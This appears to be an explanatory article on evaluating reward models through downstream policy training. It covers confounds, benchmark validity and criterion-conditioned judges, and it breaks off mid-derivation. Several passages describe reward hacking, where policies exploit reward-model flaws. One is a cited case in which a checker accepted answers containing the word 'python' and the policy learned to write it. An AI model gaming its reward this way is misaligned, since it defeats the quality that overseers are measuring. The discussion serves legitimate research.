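# Testing reward models by training policies on them: confounds and circular evaluation

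## What a downstream validation experiment is meant to show

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers build reward models because they can't write a formula for much of what they want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a sensible refusal. In training, a language model, called the policy, answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's choices between answers.

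There are two main ways to compare reward models. The one that takes less compute is to count how often each model agrees with the labels in a benchmark, a fixed set of answers already labeled as better or worse. The direct way, called downstream validation, is to train policies with the reward models and see how good the policies become. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the "ultimate test" of a reward model, reasoning that in principle only the trained language model's performance matters.

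### What a reward model computes

The most common kind is the scalar reward model. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and fit that number to pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x is

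P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labeled pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred answer up relative to the other. Only the difference counts: adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A 3 from one reward model and a 3 from another therefore have no common meaning, and nobody can rank two reward models by the average reward that their policies reach. Something outside both has to measure the policies.

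A generative judge is an ordinary language model that is given judging instructions, the prompt and one or more answers, and writes a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which instructs the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, and then choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Other judges rate each answer on its own. When a judge's verdicts are used for training, it is a reward model too.

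Both kinds usually carry a single standard of quality, which the scalar model has absorbed from its training pairs and the judge takes from its instructions. A criterion-conditioned reward model receives the standard as an input: a written principle, rubric or checklist that comes along with the prompt and the answer. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, define it as a function

S(principle, prompt, answer) → a real number

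and motivate it with a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should go into detail. The same two answers to the same question ought to get different rewards in the two settings. If the principle stays fixed, S is just an ordinary reward model for that principle. If the principle changes, the same weights supply a different reward. So a training run under one principle tests one of the many reward functions that a criterion-conditioned model can supply, and says little about the rest.

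### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the answer labeled best above the others. With two answers per item, guessing yields 50%. Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and makes it easier to tell a good reward model from one that scores well by chance.

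Which answer is better depends on the criterion. In a made-up example, the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" Answer A is "Yeast gives off gas." Answer B explains that yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and releases carbon dioxide, which a stretchy network of gluten traps in bubbles. A is better under the criterion "prefer the shortest correct answer", and B is better under "prefer the answer that explains the mechanism". A scalar reward model that is given only the prompt and the answers assigns each answer a single score, so it ranks the two the same way under both criteria. If each criterion counts as a separate test item, the model gets one of the two items right however good it is, and it would score exactly 50% on a test made up of such reversed pairs.

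Benchmarks differ in where they state the criterion for a good response, and this determines which reward models can take the test. Yu and colleagues' RABench supplies the principle as a separate text, while *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) writes it into the prompt. In one *RMGAP* item, on the definition of armed robbery, a terse, highly formal answer is right when the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one is right when the prompt asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A scalar reward model receives the prompt as input, so it can be tested fairly on such items.

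A benchmark score also depends on how the labels were made. For RABench, Yu and colleagues had four language models score and rank the answers, merged the results into a consensus, and kept only the rankings that two human annotators both accepted. A high score on RABench therefore means agreement with those rankings, which may be a good standard but are not the only possible one.

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark score leaves out things that matter in training. An item counts the same whether the reward model scores the right answer slightly or far above the others, while most training algorithms use the size of the gap. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and others (2025), who found that both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of the scores it gives to a policy's answers affect training. The test answers also come from other models, which wrote them before the policy under training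 existed.

### How a reward model shapes a policy's answers

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so best-of-N shows which answers the reward model selects, not what a policy would learn from it. A larger N provides more good answers to choose from, but Frick and colleagues note that it also raises the chance that an answer scores highest by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

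In policy-gradient training the weights do change. Lambert describes the loop: the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, the optimizer takes a step that makes high-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle starts again with fresh answers from the updated policy. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each step and trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Both typically pursue the objective

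maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r] is the average reward of the policy's answers, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the starting policy. The coefficient β is the KL strength, and a large value keeps the policy close to where it began. When β is near zero, the policy follows the reward alone, which can take it far from anything the reward model saw in training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, observe that the reward model then has to extrapolate. Reward hacking begins when the extrapolation fails and the reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

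Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model while it runs. It trains the policy on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer by minimizing

−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

which is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the policy's own log-probability ratio in place of the score r. A reward model can still do its work beforehand, by labeling the pairs. Frick and colleagues did it this way. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and let each reward model under test score all 128,000. The top-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one. For the rejected one they drew a rank at random, using the same draw for every reward model, and took the answer at that rank. Each reward model thus produced its own training set from the same raw material. The pairs stay fixed once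 training begins, however, so a policy that drifts toward some flaw in the reward model never gets new scores for its new answers. DPO and PPO can therefore put the same reward model to quite different tests.

### Two claims that need different evidence

A downstream experiment can support the claim that policies trained with one reward model perform better than policies trained with another. Papers that introduce a new reward model tend to make this claim. *OpenRubrics* (2025) introduces Rubric-RM, which judges answers against written rubrics, and reports that a policy trained with it scored 30.3 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, against 28.2 for a policy trained with a checklist-based reward called RLCF. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a broader comparison, in which one policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is trained with scalar, checklist-based and rubric-based rewards in separate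 runs. If the runs were otherwise alike, and the gap is larger than a change of random seed would produce, the claim holds for that set-up, and no reward-model benchmark is needed to support it.

The same kind of experiment can also support the claim that a benchmark's ranking of reward models predicts which of them will train better policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the same small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, throughout and ranks the reward models by the results of best-of-N and of PPO. It then compares this order with the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings. In this design, each trained policy is one data point. Even a careful comparison of two reward models therefore tests only one prediction, which a random guess would get right half the time. The nine reward models of Frick and colleagues yield 36 pairs, but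 the pairs overlap and carry less information than 36 separate trials would.

Showing that one claim is true doesn't establish the other. A new reward model may train better policies even if the benchmark it tops is useless for choosing among the rest. A benchmark may also separate good reward models from bad ones but rank the two that a developer is choosing between in the wrong order. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open models from Alibaba, reports that one reward model came first on the benchmark RewardBench and a different one on RMB, and that in repeated experiments a higher benchmark score did not reliably predict a better policy after reinforcement learning.

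### The outcome as a function of the whole set-up

Both claims rest on the same quantity, the measured quality Y of a trained policy, which depends on much more than the reward model:

**Y = f(reward model; starting policy, algorithm, β, stopping point, prompts, seed; evaluator)**

A clean test varies only the first argument, the reward model, so any difference in Y comes from that change or from chance. To test a claim about two reward models, the experimenter compares their values of Y. To test a claim about a benchmark, the experimenter measures Y once for each reward model and correlates these values with the benchmark scores. Best-of-N fits the same expression, with N replacing β and the stopping point.

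Pan and colleagues list the choice of algorithm, the training data and the sampling procedure among the factors that confound the effect of a reward, and conclude that reported gains are often hard to interpret and harder to reproduce. The expression is also a checklist of confounds, since changing any argument after the first can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the reward model.

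| Argument | What it covers | How it can mislead if it differs between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | The language model before training on the reward | A stronger model ends up better under almost any reward |
| Algorithm | PPO, GRPO, DPO or another method | Fresh answers expose flaws that fixed pairs leave hidden |
| β | The penalty for leaving the reference model | A looser limit allows more learning and more reward hacking |
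| Stopping point | The training step at which the policy is scored | A late stop can catch one policy after its quality has begun to fall |
| Prompts | The questions used in training | A reward model does better on prompts like those it learned from |
| Seed | The random draws in sampling and training | Two runs with the same reward model give different policies |
| Evaluator | The people, programs or models that score the result | An evaluator with one reward model's tastes favors that model's policy |

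Unlike the training settings, the evaluator affects only what the experimenter believes about the policy. Holding the evaluator fixed is not enough to make comparisons fair. If an LLM judge shares its errors with one of the reward models, it distorts every comparison in the same direction, and keeping the judge the same makes that distortion more consistent.

Frick and colleagues came close to the clean design. They changed only the reward model, and their evaluators were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. But any experiment that holds an argument of f fixed shows how f behaves only at that value, and they say their findings are specific to one base model and to DPO. This limit matters because a reward model's effect on quality depends on the other arguments. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for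 RLHF depends on the training set-up, and that benchmark scores which predicted best-of-N results well predicted PPO results much less well.

### Why many benchmarks come without the test

The main obstacle to downstream validation is expense. Frick and colleagues tested only nine reward models because of cost, and evaluating the resulting policies took 12,190 human votes. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling but only 17 with PPO. Validation is also awkward because people build benchmarks to avoid the same training runs that would show whether the benchmarks work.

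*RMGAP* is a recent case in which Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model configurations on 1,097 items. Each item has four answers in different styles, along with prompts that make each answer in turn the right one. In their limitations section, they write that they did not examine whether strong results lead to better policies. They cite earlier work which found that gains on benchmarks may not transfer, and they leave full PPO or DPO training to future work.

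In Zhou and Li's tests, the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the right answer in 69.97% of pairs, and Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model prompted to rank all four answers at once, did so in 69.77%. But when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the scalar model kept its full ranking of the answers in 57.95% of cases and the larger model in 16.34%. A policy trained on the less stable rewards might learn much less, or the instability might average out over thousands of prompts and do little harm. It would take training runs to find out whether accuracy or consistency better predicts how well a policy learns.

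## Choosing reward models that differ only in what is being tested

Training one policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and another with Qwen3-235B would not show whether accuracy or consistency matters more. The first is a scalar model, and the second is a prompted judge about thirty times its size. If one policy turned out better, either of those differences could be the reason.

Publicly available reward models usually differ in base model, size, training data, output format and reward scale all at once. This matters little to a developer who only wants to pick one, because a benchmark that predicts which model will train the best policy is useful whatever the cause. But a researcher who wants to attribute the better policy to one particular difference, such as a higher benchmark score or more accurate use of a written criterion, needs reward models that are alike in everything else.

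### Five differences and how to remove them

A reward model inherits its base model's knowledge, so one built on a base with strong mathematics will probably judge mathematical answers well whatever preference data it is later trained on. (If the base is also the policy's own, a lineage match, there are further complications.) Retraining the candidates on one base removes this difference. Malik and colleagues similarly advise developers to use a top-scoring reward model's recipe in their own set-up, rather than the finished model. For scalar models, retraining takes little compute compared with training the policy. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 24 to 30 hours on an eight-GPU node for each of its main scalar reward models, against 864 for the policy run. Its generative judge took 512, so retraining generative judges on a shared base requires far more compute.

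Retraining also lets the experimenter keep the training data the same across reward models. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a generative judge, using the same two base models and a common pool of 60,000 preference pairs. It lists public reward models only for reference, because they differ in training data and base model. However, one of the rival methods needs human-written critiques, which only 12,000 of the pairs have, so it trains on only those pairs. Its results could differ from the others' because of the method or because it had less data.

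A reward model's size can greatly affect the results of policy training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward signals. In one, a policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Larger models also tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance across sizes may reflect only model size. The experimenter can use one size, or train every method at two sizes and compare methods within each size.

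Output format changes what the policy can learn from. A scalar model's scores show how much better one answer is than another, while a pairwise judge may return only a win or a loss. With win-or-loss rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all win. The formats can also fail differently. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that output a score directly stayed robust. Judges also differ in whether they reason before giving a verdict. One way to bring the formats closer is to prompt every model with a yes-or-no question about the answer and use log P(Yes) − log P(No) as the reward, as Wang and colleagues do with both their one-token model and their reasoning judge.

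Reward scale is easy to overlook because accuracy doesn't depend on it. Multiply all of a reward model's scores by ten and its benchmark score stays the same. But in the objective E[r] − β · KL, the change has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so two reward models with identical rankings can train policies under very different KL strengths. To prevent this, the experimenter can score a fixed set of the starting policy's answers with each reward model, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and train on

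r′ = (r − μ) / σ

GRPO in its usual form already standardizes rewards within each group of answers to a prompt, so a constant factor cancels. Standardizing still leaves differences in how reward models spread their scores within a prompt. Those differences should remain, because the spread is part of what makes a reward model useful.

### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got a matched set of reward models by damaging labels. Their ten reward models all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and differed only in the share of training pairs whose labels the researchers had flipped at random. Each then trained the same policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same PPO settings and no KL penalty. Each reward model took a turn as the gold evaluator while the other nine played the imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings.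 For each pairing, Wen and colleagues computed how much of the available improvement the substitute had delivered:

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the gold evaluator's average score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy trained on the substitute, and π* the policy trained on the gold evaluator itself. A value of 1 means π scores as well as π*, and a negative value means training on the substitute made the policy worse.

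Accuracy on RewardBench predicted this quantity only loosely. Spearman's ρ was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. The reward models all had the same base model, size and output format, so those can't explain the differences. Wen and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing N in best-of-N. The gold score hardly fell when the undamaged reward model was the gold evaluator, but when the gold evaluator was the model trained on 15% flipped labels, the score dropped noticeably for nearly every substitute, even in pairings of similar accuracy.

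Part of the trouble may be that the policy didn't write the benchmark's answers. Razin and others warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that this mismatch can make an accuracy figure misleading. Wen and colleagues tried testing on answers from the model they were going to train, but this didn't reliably help. ρ rose slightly under PPO, to 0.648, but fell under best-of-N, to 0.644. This result isn't decisive, because the answers came from the policy before training, and PPO moves the policy away from them. Taking five answers per prompt instead of two helped a little, raising ρ under PPO from 0.642 to 0.671. Accuracy on the benchmark's math items barely predicted PPO results on math prompts (0.145).

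Random label flips are also a mild kind of damage. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a reward's errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they review, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a policy's score on a math test by about four points (72.0% against 75.9%). In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because a policy can learn to write "python" but can't learn to trigger random errors. Reward models in use have errors that policies can learn to exploit, so policies trained with equally accurate reward models may well differ more than Wen and colleagues found.

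*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with nearly the same accuracy: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference. Each judge supervised PPO training of a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer from another model, STEP3-VL-10B, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the reference also got −1. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score across science and math, coding, instruction following and general chat kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

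This is good evidence that equal benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee equal policies. It is weaker evidence about why the policies differ, because RRM-32B is more than twice as large as Qwen3-14B and was specially trained as a judge.

### What a score for the judge's reasons adds

Lai and colleagues' explanation is that RRM-32B is often right for the wrong reasons. In their illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies, but because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained by such a judge might learn to write bulleted lists. To measure this, they had Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, write a reference rationale for each test item and check whether the judge's own rationale hit the same decisive points. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts, 59.0% on HelpSteer3, 36.7% on RewardBench 2 and 62.4% on PPE-Preference failed the check. The figures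 for Qwen3-14B were 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%. Their Fidelity Score, or F-Score, counts only items where both the verdict and the rationale pass:

F-Score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a failed rationale)

They also ran a better-matched test, training two judges from Qwen3-8B with the same data and hyperparameters. One was rewarded for correct verdicts alone, while the other's reward also required a sound rationale. The two judges differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on all three benchmarks, but their F-Scores on HelpSteer3 were 40.4 and 47.8, respectively. The policies trained with these judges averaged 57.6 and 59.7, up from 53.9 before training. The same comparison at 14 billion parameters gave 59.4 and 61.7, though there the second judge was also more accurate. Training for correct verdicts alone raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%,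 yet its policy scored slightly lower than the one trained with plain Qwen3-8B as the judge (58.1). They report no spread across seeds for these averages, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues then correlated each metric with the policies' average scores. On HelpSteer3, Pearson's r was 0.947 for the F-Score and 0.366 for accuracy. They don't say how many judges they included, but the count comes to seven: the two untrained Qwen3 models, the four judges trained from them, and RRM-32B. With those seven, a single assumed score for the RRM-32B policy reproduces five of the six published correlations. RRM-32B is the odd one out, and the correlations for the two metrics are much closer when recomputed without it, from the published scores of the other six judges.

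| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | F-Score, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-Score still does better, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Two of the six judges were also trained to do well on almost exactly what the F-Score measures, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from the metric and how much from the training. Because Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales and did the checking, the F-Score also partly measures agreement with Gemini-3-Pro. That model has the lowest failure rate of any judge on all three benchmarks. Human annotators largely agreed with its checks, though on a sample of only 53.

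The F-Score looks most convincing as a warning sign. RRM-32B scored 30.6 on HelpSteer3, the lowest of the judges that Lai and colleagues tested. Its accuracy looked normal, but anyone who had computed the F-Score beforehand would have had a reason to distrust the judge.

### The criterion or the judge

With a criterion-conditioned reward model, there is one more thing to separate. Suppose that a judge J, given a criterion c, trains a better policy than a baseline reward model B. The gain has two parts:

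Y(J, c) − Y(B) = [Y(J, no criterion) − Y(B)] + [Y(J, c) − Y(J, no criterion)]

The first bracket is the effect of J being a different, perhaps stronger, judge. The second is the effect of the criterion. A study that trains policies only with J-plus-criterion and with B measures the sum of these effects and can't determine how much each contributes.

The case study by Yu and colleagues is of this kind. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy with GRPO on 2,000 safety prompts, using their reward model RewardAnything and one written principle. The principle was to refuse harmful requests, rarely refuse harmless ones, and refuse gently while offering an alternative. They trained a baseline policy under the same settings with a scalar reward model from the Skywork series. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that only look dangerous, the RewardAnything policy wrongly refused slightly fewer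 safe prompts than the Skywork policy, and more of its proper refusals were constructive. It also clearly won on general text quality on MT-Bench, where the judge was GPT-4.1, one of the four models that had labeled RewardAnything's training data.

The gentler refusals are plausibly due to the principle, since a general-purpose reward model would not be expected to favor them. The MT-Bench result is harder to attribute to the principle, because a judge that is better at chat could improve general text quality under almost any sensible principle. On RM-Bench, which tests resistance to superficial style, RewardAnything beats Skywork's reward model on chat (76.7% against 69.3%) and by a wide margin on math, though it trails on safety (90.2% against 96.0%). RewardAnything also reasons before it scores and shares its base model with the policy.

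Wang and colleagues used a different principle for each prompt, extracted from human feedback. Most are short phrases such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". Only the judge saw the principle, not the policy, which was Qwen3-32B trained with GRPO. On Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions where Gemini-2.5-Pro grades the answers, the policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6, against 47.5 for a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model. On WildBench it rose from 67.6 to 70.3, while the Bradley-Terry policy scored 67.4. On MT-Bench the two were close, at 9.50 and 9.45.

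The two reward models behind the substantial eight-point lead on Arena Hard had little in common. One was a reasoning judge built from Qwen3-32B, which was also the policy's base model. The other, the Bradley-Terry baseline, returned a single number and was apparently built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, like the paper's other scalar models. Wang and colleagues had also trained a scalar model that takes a principle, using similar data, and it was a closer match for the baseline. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, it scored 76.3% to the baseline's 68.9%. They used it to train a different policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but didn't train that policy with the baseline for comparison, so that run doesn't isolate the effect of the principle either.

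Scores on PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues built to test how well reward models follow principles, give another reason to doubt that this ability explains the result. The Bradley-Terry model, which is never given a principle, scored 89.5%, while the reasoning judge used to train the winning policy scored 83.8%. Most of the benchmark's principles are qualities like accuracy, relevance and completeness. A good answer usually has all of them, so a reward model can score well without using the principle.

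*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of a checklist, because it includes a run with the same judge and no checklist. The study introduces RLCF, the checklist-based reward that served as a baseline for Rubric-RM. For each of 130,000 user instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. The same model then scored pairs of answers on every item from 0 to 100, with help from small programs for requirements that code could check. The weighted average of the scores determined which answer was "chosen" and which "rejected", and the study used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with the clearest differences. In one comparison run, the same 72B judge scored answers with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. In another, it used four fixed criteria: instruction following, helpfulness,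 truthfulness and honesty.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork scalar model, 27B | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four fixed criteria | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
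| 72B judge, checklist per prompt | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three columns test instruction following, and the last two are general chat comparisons with LLM judges. (IFEval is the loose score per prompt, FollowBench the average share of constraints met, and AlpacaEval the length-controlled win rate.) On InFoBench, the checklist policy leads the Skywork policy by 2.1 points. By the formula above, that lead is the sum of −5.9 points for switching to the 72B judge and +8.0 for giving it checklists. A stronger judge can't explain the lead, because without checklists the 72B judge left the policy worse than it started on all five tests. On both general chat tests, the Skywork policy did better than the checklist policy, and on AlpacaEval even the four fixed criteria beat the checklists.

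It is still not certain that the content of the checklists caused the improvement, because a checklist also gives the judge more questions to answer, and so a finer score. In one example from the study, the judge without a checklist gave 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of gibberish in several languages. With the checklist, it gave 95.2 and 0. The code checks also contributed part of the gain. Without them, the share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint met fell from 75.3% to 73.8%, still above the 70.3% for the judge with no checklist. The quality of the checklist mattered too. Checklists written from the instruction alone, without looking at sample answers and their failings, worked just as well on InFoBench (84.3) but left the policy slightly below its starting point on IFEval (74.3).

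### Changing the criterion and nothing else

Criterion-conditioned reward models make a well-matched experiment unusually easy. Changing the text of the criterion while keeping the weights fixed produces a second reward model with the same base, size, training data and output format. The only unintended difference may be in the spread of the scores, and standardizing them corrects most of that. Three such changes to the criterion are informative.

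Removing the criterion measures the second bracket of the formula. Leaving it blank isn't always a fair test, though, because a model like RewardAnything was trained with a principle in its input and may behave oddly without one. It is safer to substitute a bland sentence such as "Good responses are preferred", which Yu and colleagues used in a benchmark test.

An irrelevant criterion, such as a checklist taken from another prompt, keeps the input length and the number of questions the same but removes the useful content. If training with it produces as good a policy as training with the real criterion, the gain came from the extra questions or the finer scores.

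A reversed criterion is the most demanding of the three. If the judge follows "prefer the shorter answer", then "prefer the longer answer" should produce a policy that writes more than the no-criterion policy, which a word count can check. The reversal has to be in the criterion's wording, because flipping the sign of the scores would reverse the policy whether or not the judge followed the criterion. A reversed criterion also works only when both directions are harmless, as with length or formality. A safety-trained judge may ignore an instruction to prefer false answers, and a policy that learned from that instruction would be bad for reasons unrelated to the question.

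None of the three studies ran the full set while training policies.

| Study | Policy and algorithm | Criterion | None | Irrelevant | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | One safety principle | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, GRPO | One principle per prompt | No | No | No |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | One checklist per prompt | Yes | No | No |

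Two of them did vary the criterion on benchmarks, which takes far less compute. Yu and colleagues gave RewardAnything principles ranging from "accuracy only" to "length only" on the hard part of RM-Bench, where detailed wrong answers are compared with concise correct ones. It scored 82.5% under the accuracy-only principle and notably lower when length was weighted equally with accuracy. The principle therefore does change its judgments, at least when the principles differ this sharply.

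Wang and colleagues' benchmark results in effect include an accidental test of an irrelevant criterion. For the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, they supplied the principle "ethical compliance", and their scalar model picked the right answer 74.5% of the time. When they instead used "accuracy of information" for the whole benchmark, the model scored 69.4% on the same questions. The whole benchmark has only a few hundred items, so the gap may be chance. But if the model's advantage depends on what the principle means, a principle about ethics should not do as well as one about accuracy on logic problems.

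## Choosing the starting policy

The ranking of two carefully matched reward models can still reverse when they train a different policy. A developer with one policy therefore has reason to test on that policy, but a researcher who wants to know whether a benchmark's ranking holds in general needs more than one starting policy. The choice of policy also affects how well a gain reflects the reward model's quality, because some language models improve on math tests even when their rewards are random.

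### Matched and mismatched reward models

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used PPO to train one policy with each of 17 scalar reward models. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Allen Institute for AI model that had learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) but not yet from preferences. The KL strength β was 0.05, and the prompts came from the Tulu 3 project's preference data. They scored the policies on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, and reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model. The starting policy averaged 54.1, while the Tulu 3 project's own DPO-trained model scored 60.3.

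| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, trained on Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

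(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

The nine good reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The three Llama-based models have the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, yet they barely improved the policy. The top scorer, at 72.9 on the benchmark, produced a policy that scored 54.5. One of the models trained on flipped labels scored 21.9 on the benchmark, slightly below the guessing rate, and produced a policy that scored 54.2.

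Malik and colleagues attribute the Llama-based models' failure to a lack of lineage match. That term usually means descent from the same base model, but here it must also mean the same branch of post-training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in the post-training done by Meta and the Allen Institute. The exact stage within a branch seems to matter less, since two of the nine good reward models started from a later Tulu model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and their policies scored 59.8 and 59.9.

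The last two rows of the table mix two kinds of mismatch, one in the model a reward model starts from and one in its training data. Comparing reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate separates the two effects. With Tulu data only, the two Tulu-based models led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and the Llama-based one to 56.4. With both data sets, the Tulu-based model led to a score of 60.4, and the Llama-based ones to 54.5 and 55.8. A mismatched starting model therefore lowered the score by three to six points. Changing only the data, from Tulu to Skywork, lowered it by one or two points, to 58.5.

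Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the prompts, since the Skywork data doesn't cover the ones used in PPO. But the two Skywork-only models also did worse in best-of-16 than eight of the nine good models, so they may be worse at judging this policy's answers. That can't explain why the Llama-based models failed to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, because the best-of-16 answers came from the same policy and these models were the best at picking among them.

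Something must go wrong during training, but the experiment doesn't show what. Stopping too late is an unlikely cause, because the scores come from the best checkpoint. Malik and colleagues also tried a looser β of 0.0325 and the gap remained, but this change would compensate only for a small difference in reward scale. The Llama-based reward models may have pulled the policy toward Llama's style, since reward models slightly favor text from their own base model.

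The experiment used only one policy, so it can't show that the Llama-based reward models would do better with a policy from their own branch. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model would test this. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, because some of the winning judge's lead may be due to the base model it shared with the policy.

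### Why a perfect ranking can train slowly

Razin and others, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one reason why a reward model might rank a policy's answers well and still train it poorly. Their central quantity is the reward variance, the spread of the scores that a reward model r gives to a policy π's answers to the same prompt x:

Var[r] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²], with y drawn from π

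Here r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. The definition depends on the policy because the average weights each answer by how likely the policy is to write it. An answer the policy almost never writes contributes almost nothing, however well the reward model ranks it.

A policy-gradient step makes an answer more or less probable according to how far its score lies above or below the average:

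∇E[r] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x)) · ∇log π(y | x)]

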